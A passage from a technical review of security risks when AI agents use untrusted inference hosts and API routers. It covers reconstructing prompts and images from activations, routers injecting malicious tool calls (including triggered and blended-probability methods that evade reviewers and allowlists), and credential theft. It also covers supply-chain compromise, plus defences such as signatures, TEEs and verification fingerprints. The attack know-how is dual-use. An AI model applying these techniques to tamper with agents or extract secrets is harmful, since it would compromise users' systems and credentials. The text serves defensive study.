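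Fan and Wang measured how much a small error in a layer's output grows when traced back to the layer's input, and found that the nonlinear functions hardly enlarged it. This seems to contradict Qu and colleagues, who blame the model's nonlinearity for the failure of simple searches. The difference in depth may explain much of the disagreement, since five blocks are far easier to invert than three quarters of a 65-billion-parameter model.

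Results for the classifier differ more. Fan and Wang recovered 43% with it on Qwen3-8B, while its inventors reported 90% or more on other models. Qwen3 may resist the method, or Fan and Wang may have trained the classifier on less suitable data. Their own search recovered 99.5% in the same test, so the discrepancy matters little to someone running an open model.

Prompts in these tests were much shorter than an agent's. Fan and Wang used sets of prompts averaging 36 and 112 tokens, about a thousandth of a 100,000-token context or less. The time their search needs grows with the square of the length, so running it on the whole context at once would take very long. But an attacker has no deadline and can work through a long prompt in pieces from the beginning. Much of an agent's context, such as tool descriptions and public library code, can also be guessed. Long contexts probably slow the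 attack more than they reduce its accuracy, although these experiments are not enough to confirm that.

A worker keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for the next turn. A dishonest owner learns nothing extra from them, because the worker calculates them from the activations it receives. They might still help an outsider who breaks into the machine after the activations are gone.

### Reconstructing images

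Agents that use a browser often send screenshots to the model. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Chang et al., 2026) extends the black-box attack to images. A model that accepts images divides each one into patches and turns them into vectors, which travel in the same sequence as the text. The attacker must first find the image vectors in that sequence. Special tokens mark where an image begins and ends, and their vectors hardly change with the surrounding content, so the attacker can send their own image, record the marker vectors, and look for the closest matches in the victim's sequence. This method found every image vector at every layer tested in Gemma 3, Phi 4 Multimodal and Qwen 2.5 VL, and 92–93% of them at the last layer of Llama 4 Scout.

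One reconstruction method estimates the pixels of each image patch from its vector at two resolutions, then merges and cleans up the results. In tests on everyday photographs run through Gemma 3, images reconstructed from the vectors entering the language model had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.74, where 1 means identical. This fell to 0.53 for vectors taken three quarters of the way through the model. The other method converts the vectors into a summary of the image's content and uses it to steer an image generator. It works about equally well at any depth, but its images tend to show the right kind of object in the wrong arrangement.

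Images leak more when the model turns them into more vectors. When Luo, Chang and colleagues enlarged the same small pictures so that Qwen 2.5 VL produced 324 vectors for each instead of 4, the average pixel error of the reconstructions nearly halved. Bigger models also leaked more. The reconstruction error was about a third lower on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma than on the 4-billion-parameter one.

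High-resolution screenshots should be vulnerable for the same reason, but the experiments don't show that an attacker could read them. The reconstructions were 64 pixels square, far too small for the text on a screen, and the test images were photographs of objects, scenes and faces. A model trained only on faces did poorly on anything else. An attacker who trained on screenshots might be able to tell a login page from a spreadsheet, but recovering the words would be much harder.

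### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to run more of the first layers on the client. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the cloud never receives anything with "a direct algebraic relationship to the token vocabulary", and treats this as a different kind of privacy boundary. However, Fan and Wang's attack worked with only an indirect relationship, even when they also set half of the activations to zero. With two blocks on the client, 99.8% of the tokens the attack produced for general questions were correct, and with seven blocks 77.7% were. The result on Llama-65B is more discouraging, since it implies that keeping three quarters of the model on the client might not be enough, and a client that can run that much of the model has little reason to use other people's machines.

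Another approach is to distort the activations before sending them. Fan and Wang compared random noise, zeroing the smallest values, and their own method, PriPert, which chooses the values to zero so that errors grow as much as possible when an attacker tries to reconstruct the prompt. The figures below are for the smallest Qwen3 model on general questions. GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 4.

| Change to the activations | Share of reconstructed tokens that were correct | Answer quality |
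|---|---|---|
| Very weak noise (0.0001) | 99.8% | 3.16 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| Noise of 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Smallest half set to zero | 92.9% | 2.36 |
| PriPert, half set to zero | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, 90% set to zero | 3.5% | 2.34 |

Random noise protects the prompt only when it is strong enough to ruin the answer. Luo, Yu and Xiao found the same with a more formal method that adds calibrated noise to the token vectors. It cut their attack's success rate from 99.7% to 7% or less at the second layer of GPT-2, but the model then produced little more than the word "The" repeatedly. On Llama-65B, Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of the tokens under noise with a standard deviation of 1.

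Noise protects an agent's context even less if the client resends all of it on every turn. If the client adds fresh noise each time, a worker could average the copies, and averaging 25 copies would reduce the noise to a fifth. The client can avoid this by sending only the new tokens, provided the same workers keep their caches.

PriPert looks much better in the table, but it did badly on Falcon3-1B. Zeroing half the values there cut the average answer score to 1.19 and still left 58.5% of the reconstructed tokens correct. PriPert is also slow, at about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a gaming card, so a 100,000-token context would take over seven minutes to prepare. The time could fall to about 1.2 seconds per 1,000 tokens if the client protected only sensitive words, but that requires a reliable way to identify them.

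I'd-rather-not-say words can also come back in the answer.

In one of Fan and Wang's examples, the user asks why some people enjoy being scared by horror films and roller coasters while others avoid them. Under PriPert's strongest setting, the reconstructed prompt is gibberish, but the model's reply restates the question almost in full, so a server that generates the reply can read the question in it. Any defence of this kind is limited in this way, because activations that let the model answer well must still contain most of the prompt's meaning.

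In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026) train the activations to carry as little information about the prompt as possible while remaining useful for the task. They report up to a 35% reduction in attack success. With a 35% reduction, an attack that recovers 99% of tokens would still recover about 64%, whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points.

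Shuffling adds less overhead but has a narrower use. Luo, Yu and Xiao suggest that a coordinator could collect prompts of equal length from several users and submit them in random order, so that an attacker can't match their own text to the resulting vectors to train a classifier. They did not measure how well this works. It suits overnight batches better than an agent waiting for its next step, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who has the weights and can generate matching pairs independently.

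Cryptographic computation would hide the activations from the workers. A 2023 system cited by Luo, Yu and Xiao needed 14 minutes to produce one token with Llama-7B, about 840 times as long as ordinary inference. A 5,000-token reply would take about seven weeks. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be hundreds of times faster to be useful to an agent. A compromise called SecureInfer runs the sensitive steps inside a TEE and the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. According to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, it achieves 3.7 times the throughput of running everything in the TEE, but the operator then has to trust the hardware.

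### Secrets with one wrong character

A competitor who recovers 88% of a source file learns nearly everything about it, but 88% of a password may be useless. *PANOPTICON* (2026), a test set for leaks of personal data, therefore distinguishes the share of exact tokens recovered from the share of named entities (such as people and places) recovered.

An airline review that Qu and colleagues reconstructed shows why. Their attack recovered everything after the opening word for word, including the type of aircraft and the free pillow, but it changed the flight number from JP650 to "pp250". The attack relies partly on a language model's predictions of the next word, which help little with an arbitrary code. Yet Luo, Yu and Xiao recovered the date "07 November 1960" intact from the last layer of Llama-3.2, so attacks don't always fail on structured text.

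Suppose the software firm's deployment token is a random string of 20 model tokens and that errors are independent. An attack with 99.5% accuracy per token would recover the whole string about 90% of the time. At 88.4% accuracy the chance falls to about 8.5%, and at 50% to about one in a million. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. Random fragments are hard to guess from context, but Fan and Wang found unusual medical terms easier to recover than everyday words, because the vectors for the medical terms are further from any others.

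An attacker with the model's weights can also check and correct the first result. If the client adds no noise, the attacker can run the recovered string through the earlier layers, find where the activations stop matching, and try every token in the vocabulary at that position. For a 20-token secret and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 trials, provided the text before the secret is correct. The deployment service can't prevent this by locking the account after a few wrong passwords, because the attacker tests every guess on their own machine.

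## Changing the model's reply before the agent acts on it

A machine's owner who changes the replies it sends back can make an agent act on computers the owner has no other access to. In a chat, a false reply does limited damage, because a person reads it and decides what to do next. An agent runtime mostly checks the form of a reply, and it runs any tool call that names a known tool and has arguments of the right type. If the model writes a command that downloads an installer and the owner replaces the download address, the command is still valid, so the runtime runs it. A coding agent's commands usually run with the developer's own access to files and passwords.

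This attack also bypasses the model's training. In prompt injection, the better-known attack on agents, someone hides instructions in a web page or a file, and a well-trained model may refuse to follow them. When someone rewrites the reply afterwards, the agent never receives what the model wrote, even if the model behaved correctly.

Most of the evidence comes from routers. A developer who uses a router enters its address in the agent's settings, in place of the model provider's. Like Darkbloom's coordinator, the router has to decrypt each request before passing it on, and it can edit the reply on the way back. Routers also form chains. A developer might buy access from a reseller on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. The reseller buys from an aggregator that uses OpenRouter, which forwards the request to a company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but any of the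 others could also alter a tool call.

The owner of a machine that runs the whole model can also change the reply, as a router's owner can. In split inference, the worker that picks the tokens could do this too. The router studies did not test rented Macs or office workstations, so applying their results to these machines is an inference. It is a strong inference about what an owner could do, and the owner of an inference host even has an advantage over a router's owner, because no separate provider holds an original reply that would expose the change. The studies are only weak evidence of how often owners do it, since people who resell model access differ from people who rent out a laptop or share a workstation with colleagues. On Darkbloom, an owner would first have to defeat the protections around the provider program.

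### What 428 routers did

The first large measurement is *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed commentary on the study, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router, connected a coding agent in a sandbox, and gave it realistic tasks involving shell commands and package installation. They executed every returned tool call and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a call into an attacker-controlled command or dependency.

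Liu and colleagues divide the attacks into two core classes and two variants:

- *Payload injection* changes a tool call on its way back to the agent.
- *Secret exfiltration* copies credentials from the traffic and changes nothing, so the agent's operator has nothing to notice.
- *Dependency-targeted injection* is a form of payload injection that swaps the name of a software package for a similar name the attacker has registered. The download still comes from the usual package index, so a filter that checks only web addresses lets it through.
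- *Conditional delivery* is payload injection that waits for a trigger, such as a keyword, a time of day or a number of requests.

Nine routers injected malicious code, and 18 routers abused credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. HD Moore used fake secrets in a similar way.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
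| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money from a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One paid router in 28 is a slightly higher rate than eight free routers in 400, but a single case is too few for a comparison. All the credential abuse came from free routers.

A test could easily miss the two routers with triggers. One left replies unchanged for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking a person, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise services, so the rate is weak evidence about large commercial routers.

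Liu and colleagues also showed how an honest router can pass traffic to a dishonest one. They set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's services sent about two billion tokens through them. This traffic exposed 99 credentials from 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the researchers could have run commands through all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent executed tool calls without asking for approval.

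### Why a later study found no injections

A newer measurement seems more reassuring. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays (routers) that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions and confirmed no cases of injected content.

This result would not be surprising even if the relays came from the same population as the earlier routers. Nine in 428 is about 2.1%, and at that rate a random sample of 20 would contain no injecting router about 65% of the time. But the population was probably different, because Wu and colleagues recruited most of their relays from services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal. They also sent fixed, standalone requests without bait credentials or a working agent, and they point out that such requests might not trigger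 an attack that depends on tools, credentials or a long session.

Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The calls may not have been malicious, but a runtime that executes every call it receives would have run them. A runtime should therefore enforce its own tool permissions rather than rely on the remote service to respect them.

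Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official interface did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had inflated the count or added text to the prompt. Added text would matter to an agent's operator, because a relay that inserts instructions into a request can influence the tool call without editing the reply.

### What coding agents do with an altered call

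Liu and colleagues built a proxy that carried out all four attacks on four agent programs. None of the programs checked whether the reply was the one the provider had sent, and the altered calls reached the agents in a usable form. The test did not measure how many of those calls the agents would execute, since a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped them.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured that next step. Their test system, SIDEL, recorded the normal exchanges between an agent and a model while the agent fixed a bug in a real software project. It then replayed the recorded replies to a fresh copy of the agent, altering one at a randomly chosen turn. Because the replies were otherwise identical, the researchers could attribute a change in the agent's actions to the alteration.

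They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data, and compromising software dependencies. Each was a shell command, a new file or an edit to an existing one. They tried all 400 on three bug-fixing tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for each combination of settings, and inserted them in four increasingly subtle ways:

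1. The router discards the model's reply and sends only the malicious call.
2. It keeps the reply and adds the malicious call at the end, so the agent also does the work the model intended.
3. It inserts the call and has a language model rewrite the explanation to match.
4. It generates a new reply that blends the original task with the attack.

To produce the blended reply, the router runs the model twice in parallel. One copy receives only the task, while the other also receives the original answer, the malicious call and an instruction to include it. For each new token, the router mixes the two copies' probabilities,

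p = 0.75 p_attack + 0.25 p_task

and picks a token from the result. The text then has no join between an honest part and an inserted part. This method needs the model's probability for every possible token, which commercial interfaces don't normally provide but every inference host has to calculate anyway. It may therefore suit the owner of a rented machine better than the owner of a router.

The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Their own safeguards blocked none of the malicious calls, whichever method the router used.

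This was not just because the researchers had turned the safeguards off. They also tested more cautious settings, and the result was still 0%.

| Agent | Settings tested | Malicious calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Plan, accept edits, auto, bypass permissions | 0% in each |
| Codex | Auto, full access | 0% in each |
| Cursor | Auto-review, run everything | 0% in each |
| OpenCode | Plan, build with everything allowed | 0% in each |

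Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent look at files without changing anything, but the restriction is an instruction to the model. Fu and colleagues found that the program still executed a forbidden call when the router supplied one. The settings with automatic review failed because the agent sent its review request through the same router, which could tamper with the reviewer's answer too.

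The study left out Claude Code's default setting, in which a person approves the agent's actions. That person might notice a strange command, although the third and fourth methods produce an explanation that makes the command look routine. No one has measured how often people would catch it. The 401 unattended sessions on the decoy relays suggest that many users don't review commands before they run.

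The attack barely affected the bug fixes, so an operator might not notice it from the agent's work. In a separate comparison of four models behind Claude Code, the rate of successful fixes fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, and the agent needed at most about two extra turns on average. In one run, the agent was investigating a false warning in a code-checking tool when the attacker altered the model's reply so that the agent would download a script from the internet and run it. The agent did so on its fourth turn, and the session continued.

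The researchers used only three tasks and ran each combination of task and malicious call once. They also designed the calls themselves, so the results do not indicate how often real attackers would succeed. But none of the 1,200 attempts in each setting was blocked, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Allowlists and second opinions

Fu and colleagues then added two kinds of check to Claude Code. An allowlist let a command through only if the web domains it contacted and the packages it installed were on an approved list. Alternatively, a separate language model reviewed each call before the agent ran it. The researchers connected to the reviewing model directly, so the malicious router could not change its answers.

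| Check | Reply replaced | Call added | Explanation rewritten | Reply blended | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

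Differences of a few points in this table may not mean much. The allowlist's score rose by nine points between the first two methods, though it should hardly have changed, because the allowlist is a fixed rule and both methods insert the same 400 calls.

A similar allowlist did much better in the earlier study by Liu and colleagues. It blocked every malicious sample and only 1% of harmless commands, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. But every malicious sample either fetched something from an unapproved domain or installed an unapproved package, which are the two things the filter checks for. Nearly a third of SIDEL's malicious calls create or edit files. An allowlist can't catch an edit that weakens a password check, because the edit contacts no domain and installs nothing. The filter also failed every time when Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about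 it and put the hostile code on an approved domain.

They also tried scoring each call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns. This flagged 89% of the plain injections but only about half of those designed to evade detection. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls.

A reviewer that blocks half of the attacks is less useful when the attacker can try repeatedly, and the owner of an inference host may receive a hundred requests a day from the same agent. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would get through 97% of the time. The operator could prevent this by dropping a host after the first blocked call, but only if false alarms were rare. Qwen3.6-Plus wrongly blocked between 115 and 159 harmless calls in each set of 1,200 runs, or roughly one for every eight to ten runs. A firm that gives its agent ten tasks a day would get about one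 false alarm daily, and probably more, since the count includes only harmless calls made before the attack. Real attacks should be far rarer, so the firm would soon assume that any blocked call was a mistake.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An honest router owner can still deliver altered replies if somebody has tampered with the software. LiteLLM is the most widely used open-source router, and its packaged version has been downloaded over 240 million times from Docker Hub. Many companies run it on their own servers, partly to avoid trusting an outside service. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index most Python programmers install software from. Fu and colleagues report that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

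Accounts differ on how the attackers did this. Help Net Security attributes it to dependency confusion, in which an attacker tricks an installer into fetching a public package instead of a private one with the same name. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that Liu and colleagues give the same explanation, but traces the compromise to a stolen token for publishing on PyPI. The stolen token is more plausible, because the malicious code appeared as new versions of LiteLLM itself.

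The theft of the token began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. *The Supply Chain Is the Attack Surface* describes how an attacker in late February exploited a setup mistake in Trivy's automated build system. The group responsible, TeamPCP, then attacked five software distribution systems in one week.

The reports describe stolen credentials and do not mention rewritten tool calls. But code inside a router can read and change every reply that passes through it, so the attackers could have rewritten calls too. The same could happen on a borrowed machine, even if its owner means no harm. An employee who shares a workstation, or a stranger who rents out a Mac, might unknowingly install a poisoned update to the inference server.

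Accidental flaws can have similar effects. Until a fix in August 2026, anyone with an ordinary account on a LiteLLM router could make it send the company's provider credentials to a server of their choice. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* lists this among eleven LiteLLM vulnerabilities that a Python security database added on one day in October.

### Signatures from the model provider

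Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their replies so that a runtime can detect a changed tool call, much as mail servers sign outgoing email using the DKIM standard. The runtime would include a fresh random number in each request. The provider would sign that number together with the model's name, the tool's name, the arguments and the reason the model stopped writing. The runtime would check the signature with the provider's public key before running the call. Changing a single character would make the check fail, and the random number would prevent a router from reusing an old signed reply.

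The cryptography is routine, but no major provider had deployed such signatures for tool calls when the study came out in April 2026. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* reports that OpenAI does not sign its responses, while Anthropic signs a model's extended thinking blocks but not its text or its tool calls, which can do the most damage. Providers would also have to announce that they sign every reply, since otherwise a router could remove the signature and the runtime could not detect the removal.

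Signing only the reply would leave the request unprotected. A router could add an instruction to the prompt, and the provider would correctly sign the model's reply to the altered prompt. The signature would also have to cover a fingerprint of the request, as in some proposals that Wu and colleagues mention. A router could still copy secrets from the request, because it reads the request before the provider signs anything.

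*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents receive replies piece by piece and may act on a tool call before the reply is complete. The provider's signature at the end of the reply would then arrive too late, so the runtime would have to wait for it before acting, or the provider would have to sign each piece.

On a rented machine, the inference host is the provider. If the owner of a Mac controls the signing key, the owner can sign a malicious tool call as easily as an honest one. The model's developer can't vouch for the reply, because it takes no part in the computation and never sees the result. A signature from the Mac would still prevent a coordinator or router from altering the reply undetected, and it would give the operator evidence in a dispute with the owner, but it would not show that the model had produced the reply.

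### AEGIS, a router that its owner cannot read

AEGIS, by Xie and colleagues, requires no cooperation from the model provider. It runs the part of the router that handles readable prompts and replies inside a TEE and leaves the rest, which handles accounts, scheduling and billing, on the ordinary machine.

A small program on the client requests an attestation from the TEE and compares it with the software version the client has approved. It sends the prompt only if they match. The code in the TEE then forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply unchanged. The router's owner can choose among the listed providers and accounts, but can't add an address to the list. Each piece of a reply travels through the same protected connection, so an agent can safely act on a piece as soon as it arrives.

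The code that handles the readable text is 851 lines long, short enough for a client to inspect. Xie and colleagues tested this by planting ten security flaws for two coding agents to find. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Anyone can rebuild the program from its source and check that the result matches the attestation, and a public log records each approved version so that the owner can't secretly give one client different software.

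In tests, all four attacks described by Liu and colleagues worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same code outside the TEE. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request. An agent's 100,000-token context is roughly 400 kilobytes of English text, so the delay would fall between these figures, which is a small fraction of the time the model takes to answer.

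The router's owner can still refuse or interrupt requests, and can see when they arrive, how big they are and how many tokens they use. Xie and colleagues warn that the size and timing of the pieces in a streamed reply can be enough to reconstruct some of its text. The owner is well placed to try this because they can train the attack by sending their own prompts through the system. AEGIS could hide the sizes by padding each piece, but the prototype doesn't.

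Xie and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and hardware side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as memory access patterns. This is reasonable for their prototype because the router's owner rents the computer from Amazon, which keeps it in a data centre. The exclusion would leave a much bigger gap if the router ran on a PC at its owner's home.

AEGIS's other major assumption is that the provider and the model are honest. If AEGIS forwarded the software firm's requests to a network of rented Macs, it would return whatever a Mac sent, including a tool call that the Mac's owner had written. Xie and colleagues suggest that a relay could require an attestation from the next machine before forwarding anything to it, but their prototype does not yet do this.

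## Checking that a host did the computation it was paid for

The simplest way for an inference host to cheat is to run a smaller model than the one the operator paid for. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists subtler changes: coarser number formats, a compressed cache of earlier tokens, pruned or merged weights, and an altered system prompt. A host can also change how it picks each token from the model's probabilities, or add tokens to the bill. In split inference, a worker can pass on activations that differ from the ones it calculated.

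Some of these faults happen by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls scored only 61–72% for similarity to those of a reference version. It also describes a bug that for weeks stopped Anthropic's service from picking the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. If an AI company can miss such a fault in its own service for weeks, a customer could easily miss a milder, deliberate one.

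Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define an honest service by two conditions:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

The replies of the actual service S to a request x must not differ statistically from those of the promised model M* by more than a tolerance ε, and the provider must charge the published price for the tokens used. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation.

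### Why honest machines disagree

The obvious check is to send the same request to a trusted machine and compare the answers. This fails because computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order. BF16, the usual number format for activations, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and 257 rounds to 256. This gives

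(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Most numbers in a model's activations are sums of thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the type of processor, the software, and how many other requests the machine is handling, and a different order can produce different rounding errors. Graphics processors usually add in a finer format and round at the end, which makes these errors much smaller but does not eliminate them.

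Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model and software received one prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely token. Special software can make results repeatable on identical hardware, but a network of idle Macs and gaming PCs contains many kinds of hardware.

A single different token can change everything after it, so practical checks feed the host's own reply through a reference copy of the model and compare the host's output with the copy's at each position. Small numerical differences remain even with an honest host, so every such check needs a tolerance, and it won't detect a dishonest host that stays within that tolerance.

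What counts as honest variation is partly a matter of judgement. On the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used inference program deviated from the reference about as much as a compressed cache did, and Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main set of honest machines. They ran their tests on NVIDIA's A100 and H200 data-centre processors. A network of consumer hardware would probably need a wider tolerance.

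### Recomputing the reply

Checking a reply can take much less work than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, and the processor must load the weights again for each one. Once the reply exists, a verifier can process all its tokens in a single pass. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts this check at about 1% of the original computation.

That figure does not carry over to agents. VeriLLM's formula for the relative cost is the prompt's share of all the tokens,

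T_prompt / (T_prompt + T_output),

which comes to 1% only when the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. An agent's request might have 100,000 tokens of context and a 5,000-token reply, and the same formula then gives 95%. The verifier can recover much of the saving by waiting until the task is over. The last request contains nearly the whole record, so one pass over it covers most of the earlier turns too. By then, however, the agent has already run the tool calls.

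VeriLLM uses other machines in the network as verifiers, which can also cheat. Most hosts are honest, so a verifier that approves everything without checking will usually be right. VeriLLM therefore makes each verifier submit a few values from its own activations at randomly chosen positions. These values are hard to produce without doing the work. Verifiers commit to their values before anyone reveals them, so they can't copy each other. Jobs also look the same whether a machine is answering a request or checking one.

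If the verifiers disagree, a second randomly chosen group decides. Wang and colleagues calculate that one appeal is enough if most verifiers in the network are honest. That is a strong assumption for a marketplace where one person might register many machines.

Recomputation also reduces privacy, because every verifier has to read the prompt and the reply. A software firm that already worries about showing its source code to the host would have to show it to the verifiers too. The firm could do the checking itself, but it would need hardware that can run the model.

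### Activation fingerprints and fixed seeds

A host can make checking easier by sending a short summary of its activations with the reply. The full activations would take too much space. Ong and colleagues calculate that storing only the last layer's output for 100,000 long requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take 6.7 terabytes. Their method, TOPLOC, keeps the 128 largest values once every 32 tokens, because rounding errors affect large values least, and encodes them in 258 bytes. An agent that writes half a million tokens a day would generate about 4 MB of these summaries daily.

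In TOPLOC, the verifier recomputes the activations and compares the largest values with the host's. For BF16, it accepts the result if at most 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, which sets a number's rough size, and the remaining digits differ only slightly on average. In experiments, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision and never flagged an honest host, even when the host and verifier used different GPUs.

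Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss smaller changes, such as a coarser number format. This may be compatible with Ong and colleagues' result, since they set their thresholds for BF16 and the finer FP32, while Karvonen and colleagues tested coarser formats than either. Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix that both sides know and sends the much shorter result. It needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

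Any fingerprint of this kind shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. This is a serious weakness for agents, because the owner of a rented Mac could replace a tool call with a malicious one, run the correct model over the altered reply, and submit a valid fingerprint.

Token-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, can catch this. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, and the operator and the host can agree on it in advance. For each possible token i, the software adds scaled noise to the model's score ℓᵢ,

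zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where T is the temperature (how much randomness to allow) and gᵢ is a random number fixed by the seed. The host must pick the token with the highest z. The verifier calculates the same values and measures how far the host's token falls short of the winner. More than 98% of tokens match exactly between honest machines, and where they differ there are typically only two or three plausible alternatives.

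The table gives roughly how many tokens of output each method needed to separate cheating hosts from honest ones almost perfectly.

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100–500 | 2–4 |
| Cache compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Cannot detect |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but unreliable for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware | Cannot detect |

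Token-DiFR takes longer because a slightly degraded model still picks the same token as the real model more than 95% of the time, and a matching token is no evidence of cheating. A forged tool call should be easier to spot, since it contains tokens the real model would rarely pick. But an operator who averages the scores over a day could miss 30 forged tokens among half a million. To stop an attack, the runtime would have to check each reply separately and wait for the result before acting.

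An operator can use Token-DiFR on any open model without the host's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The software firm in the earlier example could save its agent's requests and replies, rent a data-centre processor for an hour, and replay a sample. A single 5,000-token reply should be enough to detect 4-bit weights if the firm's reference copy closely matches the software on an honest host's Mac.

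### Random audits

A provider with a private model can't give customers the weights to check against. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and log the model's scores for each reply. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after receiving the reply. The provider must then prove how far the logged scores are from those of a full-precision version of the same model.

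The test measures the distance between the two sets of token probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts the tokens for which this distance exceeds 0.1. With Llama 3 70B, this happened for 0.017% of tokens in honest BF16 runs, 1.7% in runs using the 8-bit format FP8, and 11% when the provider secretly used the 8B model.

These averages overlap for single replies. With the threshold set so that fewer than one honest reply in 100,000 should fail, the test caught 1.3–10.3% of replies generated in FP8, depending on the model and the type of question, and 42–99% of replies from a smaller model. The false-alarm rate is extrapolated from a few thousand honest replies, none of which failed.

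Low detection rates are acceptable if the provider cheats often. Suppose it cheats on a tenth of requests and each bad reply has a 1% chance of detection. The number of audits needed to catch it with 95% probability is then

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

IMMACULATE adds negligible overhead for a large provider. Logging slows the provider's service by 1% or less. Proving a reply takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, but the provider has to do this for only a tiny share of requests. Guo and colleagues say that IMMACULATE needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype runs the proving step inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A purely cryptographic proof would take far more computation.

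Auditing is much less practical for a small operator in a marketplace. The firm's agent makes about a hundred requests a day, so 3,000 audits would equal a month of its work. Those audits would also test only the network as a whole, and testing each of 250 Macs equally well would take 750,000 audits.

IMMACULATE also assumes that a dishonest provider cheats to save money. Guo and colleagues exclude attackers who are willing to use more computing power than an honest provider, and they assume that the attacker cheats on at least 10% of requests. Their threat model doesn't cover a machine owner who runs the right model all month and forges one tool call.

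### Proofs and hollow models

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for a tolerance. The host converts the model's arithmetic into exact integer equations and produces a short proof that they hold. The proof doesn't reveal the weights or activations, but the host still reads the prompt.

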